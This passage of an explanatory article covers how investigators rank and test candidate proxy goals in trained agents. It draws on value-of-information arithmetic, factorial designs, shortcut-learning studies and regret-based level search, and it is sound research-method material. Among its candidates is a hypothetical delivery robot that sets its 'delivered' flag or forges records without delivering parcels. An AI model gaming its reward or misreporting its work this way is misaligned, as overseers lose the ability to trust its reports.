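If we ignore false alarms, testing the porch is worth 1.8 units before subtracting its cost, the mat 1.35, the nearest person 4.0 and the flag 7.0. Testing the first three is worth 7.15 in total and costs 6, while testing the flag alone is worth 7.0 and costs 10, so the investigators should test the first three.

| Rule | Order | Tests within the budget | Expected harm averted |
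|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: probability of at least 10%, cheapest first | Porch and mat, person | All three | 7.15 |
| Gate: harm of at least 10, cheapest first | Person, flag | Person | 4.00 |
| Sum with equal weights | Porch, mat, person, flag | Porch, mat, person | 7.15 |
| Sum with harm counted three times | Flag, porch and person, mat | Flag | 7.00 |
| RPN | Flag, person, porch, mat | Flag | 7.00 |
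| Expected value per unit of cost | Porch, mat, person, flag | Porch, mat, person | 7.15 |

The difference between 7.15 and 7.0 is too small to rely on. Testing the flag is worth $140p$, which exceeds 7.15 once $p$ passes about 5.1%. The choice also changes if the porch's probability falls below 37%. With a budget of 11 instead of 10, the best plan would be to test the porch and the flag, which together are worth 8.8.

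These comparisons assume that the investigators cannot use leftover money for anything else. If they can return it, the cost of each test should be subtracted from its value. The three cheaper tests then have a net value of 7.15 − 6 = 1.15, and the flag has a net value of −3. The flag becomes the better choice only above a probability of about 8%.

Ranking by value per unit of cost usually gives a good order when each test uses a small part of the budget, but it can fail when one test uses all of it. If the flag's probability were 6%, it would still rank last, at 0.84 per unit, but testing it would avert more expected harm than the other three tests combined. With a short list, investigators should compare every set of tests that fits the budget, since four candidates give only 16 possible sets.

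A less thorough test may also resolve the conflict. The three tests that need fewer units leave 4 unused. If a simpler test of the flag could be done with those 4 units and had a sensitivity of 0.3, it would add 0.05 × 0.3 × 200 = 3, bringing the total to 10.15, which is higher than any combination in the table.

### Setting the probability without a formula

No calibrated formula converts training correlation and ease of representation into a probability that an agent pursues a feature, so investigators have to estimate that probability, $p$, using both as evidence. Multiplying the estimate by either rating afterwards would count the same evidence twice.

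Krisper recommends describing uncertain quantities with ranges and probability distributions, then drawing many random values from them to see how the results vary. If the flag's probability could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, its test is worth between 1.4 and 14 units. Whether to test the flag first depends on how likely each value in that range is. If all values are equally likely, the average is 5.5% and the test is worth 7.7 units, which favours the flag. If the investigators think the probability is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, and so on for each doubling, the average is 3.9% and the test is worth 5.5 units, which favours the other three. An hour spent finding evidence about the flag would therefore be more useful than one spent refining the scoring rule.

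Several people should estimate $p$ separately before discussing it. Emert and colleagues recommend anonymous scoring and a moderator to reduce the noise in expert ratings. If the raters disagree, they may have different candidates in mind. One may take "pursues the flag" to mean forging records, while another may also include marking a parcel as delivered a minute early. The group should also decide beforehand how to combine the estimates. If three raters give the flag 1%, 5% and 15%, the median is 5% and the average is 7%, and these lead to different choices for the robot.

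Past tests can supply a base rate, meaning the share of comparable candidates that turned out to be real. If $k$ of $n$ earlier candidates with similar ratings tested positive, a simple starting estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Adding 1 to the number of positives and 2 to the total prevents a few results from producing an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. With two positives out of 15, the estimate is 3/17, or about 18%. The investigators can then adjust it for the details of the present case and record why.

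However, the comparison cases have to be similar. UNMASK's verification rates ranged from nine patterns in ten to none in eight, depending on the classifier and the task. A base rate from text classifiers would be of little use for a delivery robot. Results from earlier versions of the same robot would be more useful, if the investigators also kept the negative ones.

### Testing several candidates with one shift

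Listing a separate cost for each candidate can overstate the cost of testing, because one test can cover several candidates. Suppose the robot has to deliver to a dark house without a mat, next to a house with a lit porch and a mat. A robot that follows either candidate feature would go to the wrong house. If this test costs 1 unit and keeps the same sensitivity, it is worth 1.8 + 1.35 = 3.15, while separate tests would cost 2 units. In general, investigators should add up the benefits for all the candidates a test covers and subtract its cost once.

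Jackson and colleagues do something similar when a single study would inform several unknown quantities. In their air pollution model, four numbers describe how the risk of stroke rises with exposure. They treat the four together, because any data on the relationship would probably inform all of them.

The drawback of the shared street is that if the robot goes to the wrong house, the investigators don't know whether the light or the mat attracted it. That may not matter if one repair, such as training on more varied houses, would fix both problems. Otherwise they can put the light and the mat at different neighbouring houses, which separates the candidates from each other as well as from the goal.

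Factorial designs extend this idea by varying several features in every combination. If a light, a mat and a person can each be present or absent at the neighbouring house, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of street. The investigators measure the effect of the light by comparing the four kinds that have a light to the four that don't. They reuse the same episodes to measure the effects of the mat and the person.

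Detecting a change from 50% to 70% takes about 91 episodes per condition. Three separate comparisons would need 546 episodes, or 364 if they shared a control condition. If the features act independently, a factorial design gives about the same precision with 184 episodes, 23 on each of the eight kinds of street. The engineering work stays the same, because someone still has to build every feature into the environment.

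The design can also reveal combined effects that single-feature tests could miss, such as the robot going to the wrong house only when that house has both a light and a mat. But measuring how much the effect of the light depends on the mat takes about four times as many episodes as measuring an average effect of the same size. If there are many features, investigators can choose to run only some of the combinations, but then they can't separate certain average effects from certain joint ones.

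### Re-ranking and stopping

Every result changes the list. If the robot ignores the lit porch in a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the porch's probability falls from 40% to about 7%. Repeating the test would then be worth only 0.3 units, too little to justify running it. The recordings may also change the probabilities of other candidates. If they show the robot stopping at door mats and the investigators raise the mat's probability to 60%, the value of testing the mat doubles to 2.7.

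A positive result can change the list even more. Once the investigators have retrained the robot to ignore porch lights, it may rely on mats instead. They then need to estimate the other probabilities again, and negative results from before the retraining may no longer hold.

Re-ranking does not restore units already used, though. After a single test of the porch, the robot's investigators have 9 units left, which is too few for the full test of the flag, so they have to decide whether to run that test before they start.

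In *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for a similar problem in clinical trials. At each planned analysis, researchers recalculate the expected net benefit of collecting more data and stop the trial if it is no higher than a threshold, usually zero. They also note that if even perfect information would not be worth the cost, no real study can be, so researchers can stop without calculating the value of a sample. For a candidate proxy, perfect information is worth $pH$ when the investigators would otherwise leave the agent alone. For the flag, that is 10 units, exactly what its test costs, so no realistic test at that cost would be worth running.

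Looking only one step ahead can make investigators stop too soon. Dymock and colleagues show that the value of continuing for up to two more analyses is

$$\mathrm{ENBS}_{j,j+1}=\mathrm{ENBS}_j+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mathrm{ENBS}_{j+1},0)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{ENBS}_j$ is the expected net benefit of going from analysis $j$ to the next one and then stopping. The last term is never negative, because the researchers can always decline to go further.

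Suppose the robot's investigators could get extra money if they needed it, and could screen for the flag at a cost of 1 unit. The screen comes back positive 80% of the time if the robot pursues the flag and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If nobody would repair the robot because of a screen alone, the screen by itself has a net value of −1. But a positive screen, which has a 23% chance of occurring, would raise the flag's probability to about 17%. The full test would then be worth about 24 units and cost 10. Averaged over both screen results, the option of running the full test is worth 3.3 units, so the screen has a net value of 2.3. Before stopping, investigators should check whether an inexpensive screen could make a remaining test worthwhile.

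Testing should stop when the money runs out or when no affordable test, set of tests, or screen followed by a test has positive net value. It should also stop if the results could no longer affect the decision, for instance because the company has already decided to retrain the robot from scratch.

### Checking the candidates set aside

When investigators set a candidate aside, they should record the reason, the estimated ranges, and what would make them reconsider it. The note for the flag might read: "Probability 1% to 10%; full test beyond available resources; reconsider if the robot gains write access to other records or if a screen is positive." Without such a note, a later team may assume that an untested candidate had tested negative.

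Investigators should also test a few low-ranked candidates chosen at random. Testing only the top of the list shows how many high-ranked candidates are real, but not how many real ones were ranked too low. The choice should be random because the most suspicious low-ranked candidates are not typical of the rest.

The random sample estimates what fraction of low-ranked candidates are real. Five random tests with perfect sensitivity have an 83% chance of finding at least one real candidate if 30% are real, and a 41% chance if 10% are. Five negative results can't show that the ranking is good, because they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 45%. But one positive result is a reason to recheck the estimates that ranked that candidate low, and to look again at other candidates with similar estimates.

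The choice has to be truly random, so investigators should number the candidates and have a computer draw from the list before anyone considers the resources each test needs. They may have to exclude candidates that take too many resources to test, but then they can't learn anything from the sample about candidates like the flag. Teams that test several agents with the same ranking method can pool their samples, and 30 negative results would lower the upper limit to about 10%.

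## What the ranking can miss

An accurate ranking can still mislead investigators if it treats each feature separately. The feature that guides the agent may not be among the candidates, or the agent may respond to several features together. The agent's goal may also depend on the situation, and a repair that removes one proxy can expose another.

### Proxies that nobody nominated

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they overlaid a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

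Someone listing proxies for "carton" would more likely have thought of brown cardboard or straight edges than of a watermark. However, ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the cartons in the ordinary test set, far below its overall accuracy, and none of them had a watermark, which was a clue. Agents can surprise investigators in the same way. Researchers had framed the yellow-line experiment as a choice between colour and shape, until Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that much of the behaviour depended on a single colour channel.

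Failures are a good place to look for candidates missing from the ranking. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a method that compares images a classifier gets wrong, or barely gets right, with those it classifies most confidently. AI models describe both groups, and the differences become hypotheses about what the classifier relies on. On bird photographs with two artificial shortcuts, the background and a watermark, the method identified both. In one run, it found the watermark only after retraining had removed the classifier's reliance on the background.

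The original test of these hypotheses was too lenient, since it also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison, these false confirmations disappeared. But the method needs relevant failures, which training may not have produced. Training data alone can't show which feature will remain reliable either, because different causal explanations can fit the same data and imply different answers.

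### Features that work together

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a set of images in which each car appears on an urban or country background with an urban or country object beside it. The classifier has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each matched the car's type in 95% of images.

Accuracy was 97.6% on images with the same mixture as the training set. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched and 11.2 points lower when only the object was. When both were mismatched, it fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two separate drops add up to only 26.5 points.

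Alavi's analysis of a simple linear classifier explains how this can happen. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the intended feature and $s_j$ the strength of shortcut $j$. The classifier is right when

$$M=s_c+\sum_{\text{matching}}s_j-\sum_{\text{mismatched}}s_j>0.$$

Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 3 and two shortcuts, the background and the object, each have a strength of 4. If only one shortcut is mismatched, the total is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3, and the answer is still right. If both are mismatched, the total is 3 − 4 − 4 = −5, and the answer is wrong. An investigator who changed one feature at a time and recorded only the answers would find no reliance on either shortcut, although each is stronger than the intended feature.

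Alavi found this effect in a network trained to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test that measured changes in the network's scores found all eight. With agents, investigators should likewise record both the move the network makes and the probability it gives to each move.

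A ranking based on training reward can also miss a combined goal. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, lists goals that could explain the agent that Shah and colleagues trained to collect apples among monsters. An agent that wanted only apples would have neglected its shields and been defeated by the monsters. One that wanted only shields would have earned no reward, so "collect shields" would rank low as a single candidate. Yet the goal of collecting both fits the training reward and explains why the agent kept picking up shields after the monsters had gone. Two more complicated goals, collecting shields only while monsters exist and collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples, might have done equally well in training but fit the later behaviour less well.

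Adding every pair of features would make the list too long. The most useful pairs to add are those where one feature makes up for the other's failure. For example, shields keep an apple-collecting agent alive.

### Goals that change with the situation

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese at a random place in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others, and in a few it reached neither.

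To find out what determined the choice, the researchers examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the square where the routes separated, and the number of steps from the cheese to that square. The straight-line distance to that square helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent when it looked close, even if the route to it was long.

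This result is a problem for a ranking of single goals. An agent that went to the corner square and stayed there would have missed the cheese in many training mazes, so the rule based on distinguishing levels would have moved "reach the corner" down the list. But an agent could have earned nearly full reward by heading for the top right and then going to any cheese it saw nearby. That conditional goal fits much of the later behaviour, and investigators would miss it if they only rated "corner" and "cheese" separately.

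Evidence from inside the network does not remove the difficulty. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of numbers within the network) that tracked the cheese. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers in the same layer often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen. At other times the agent ignored the change, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. A network can therefore represent the intended goal but act on it only in some mazes.

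Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, suggest that subtle features of the environment may influence which goal an agent pursues by acting like an unintended instruction. They call this implicit goal conditioning, in contrast to explicit conditioning, where designers give the agent an input that specifies its goal. In a simple environment where designers could specify some goals this way but not others, they found that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. The maze study gives some support to implicit goal conditioning because measurable features predicted the agent's choice, though the prediction was still wrong in nearly a fifth of cases.

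An average choice rate can hide how an agent's choice depends on the maze. An agent that reaches the cheese in 70% of episodes may have a moderate preference for it in every maze, or it may always choose the cheese in 70% of mazes and never in the rest. Investigators can distinguish these cases by running the agent several times in each maze. If its choice is stable within a maze but differs between mazes, they should look for the maze features that predict the choice.

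### Proxies that appear after a repair

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues trained UrbanCars classifiers with a method that gives extra weight to the groups of images on which the classifier does worst. The method needs labels marking which images contain a shortcut, and the researchers varied which labels it received. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when each feature was mismatched.

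| Labels used in training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Three other methods that used labels for only one shortcut also multiplied the loss from the unlabelled one by 1.2 to 3.9.

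The larger loss can occur even if the classifier relies no more on the second shortcut than before. In the invented example, suppose retraining reduces the background's strength from 4 to 0 and leaves the object's at 4. An image with only the object mismatched used to score 3, because the matching background offset the misleading object. It now scores 3 − 4 = −1 and is misclassified. When both are mismatched, the score improves from −5 to −1, so the worst case is less bad.

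Alavi reproduced the pattern with bird photographs. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% and 85.8% respectively, and reached 98.2% when the classifier ignored both. The evidence comes from one preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs and design the experiments. Alavi also predicted that further repairs would not affect images whose misleading shortcuts had all been dealt with, but accuracy on those images fell by 8.5 points in the cat and dog experiment with four shortcuts.

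In the linear model, a repair can leave some proxies in place as long as the intended feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the intended feature has a strength of 3 and three shortcuts have strengths of 4, 1 and 1, removing the strongest shortcut is enough, because the other two total only 2. But investigators can't add up the strengths of shortcuts they haven't found. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes a related criticism of the usual evaluations, which check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses meaningful features instead.

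These experiments all used image classifiers, and an agent may respond differently to a repair. But the same masking could occur whenever two proxies favour the same action. After a repair, the negative results that most need rechecking are therefore those for features that often occurred with the removed feature.

### Whether findings carry over to other models

If related models learn the same proxies, a team can reuse results across them. In the largest relevant study, *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used one interpretable network to find 630 misleading features across 357 ImageNet classes, such as water in pictures of otters. For each class, they ranked the images by how strongly these features were present. They then measured each model's "spurious gap", its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

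All 89 models did worse on average when the misleading features were absent. The size of this gap varied by class, and the correlation between two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69, so one model's gaps typically account for roughly half of the variation in another's (0.69² is about 0.48). The gaps also varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, which led the researchers to conclude that training data matters far more than training method.

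The correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and some of the agreement may have other causes. Every model saw the same 20 images per class, so if the ten lowest-ranked pictures of a class were blurred or crowded, many models would do badly on them whether or not they relied on the misleading feature. The study could also miss features that other models used but the interpretable network did not. CLIP models, which had trained on more data, were unusually robust.

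The direction of an effect can also differ between classes. In 15.7% of classes, models did worse when the misleading feature was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the highest-ranked images, probably because they showed so much of the car that models predicted a car class instead.

Mini and colleagues found that influences on behaviour were mostly consistent across more than a dozen maze networks trained with different cheese regions. But retraining with another random seed can reverse an individual agent's preference. A proxy found in one model is therefore a good candidate for a related model and may justify a higher starting probability, but it still needs to be tested in the new model.

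### Checking the ranking against a planted proxy

Investigators rarely know an agent's true goal, so they can't tell whether their ranking put the right candidate near the top. They can check the procedure on a model in which someone has planted a proxy.

Alavi did this for image classifiers. One experiment added four shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of lines. Each matched the label in 95% of training images. The method measured how much each candidate edit changed the network's score and found all four shortcuts in all five training runs. The order in which it found them had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their strength in the network.

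This is a limited test of triage because the list of candidates already included all four shortcuts, so nobody had to think of them. The method also ranked the candidates by how the trained network responded to edits, which is much closer to a decorrelation test than to a ranking made beforehand.

A fuller check for agents would need two groups. The first would train eight maze agents, each with the cheese always beside a chosen feature, such as a blue lamp for one agent and a cracked wall for another. Training may not produce the planned proxy, so this group would also confirm that each agent follows its feature when the cheese is elsewhere. The second group would receive the training logs and the level generator, but would not be told which features were chosen. It would nominate and rank 12 candidates for each agent before testing any of them.

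If the planted feature were always on the list and the order were random, it would appear in the top three for about two of the eight agents. There would be about a 3% chance of this happening for five or more, so that result would be reasonable evidence that the ranking helped. The groups should record separately how often the feature was missing from the list, because better scoring would not fix that. They should also include some agents without a planted proxy, to see whether the second group reports one anyway, and some with combined or conditional proxies. Success would still be easier to interpret for planted proxies than for natural ones, which people may find harder to imagine.

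### Searching for bad levels without naming a proxy

Regret-based environment design doesn't require anyone to name a proxy. A search program, called the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, and the agent trains on them. If the agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, levels with the cheese outside the corner have high regret, so the adversary should choose them even if nobody has thought of the corner as a candidate.

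The aim is to find a policy that minimises the largest average regret the adversary can produce:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mixture of the available levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible reward in deployment, provided that deployment uses levels from the same set. In their basic model the agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal everywhere and have zero regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it cannot lose more than $\varepsilon$ on any mixture.

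Real adversaries search imperfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two in their grid worlds. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the training mixture and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. ACCEL also creates similar levels by editing the ones it has kept.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization when 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL was given the exact regret of each level, it was highly robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. If the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits could create them.

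Calculating the exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward, which is rarely available outside simple games. A practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. The distinguishing levels had only three chests among ten keys, so the agent was unlikely to achieve a high reward by chance. Suppose the agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 2 chests, so the adversary would discard a level that the agent needed to practise. The biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than they harmed prioritised level replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to edit levels.

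Investigators could also run such a search on a finished agent without retraining it, and check the worst levels for features they had not nominated. This would complement triage, but it would have the same problem with biased estimates and could find only levels that the generator or its edits can produce.

The search also needs a reward that correctly represents the intended goal in the levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. If a delivery robot's reward comes from the "delivered" flag, a robot that sets the flag without delivering anything earns full reward and has zero measured regret. The adversary selects for high regret, so it would not favor the levels where this happens. Investigators still have to propose the flag as a candidate themselves and check whether the parcels arrived.
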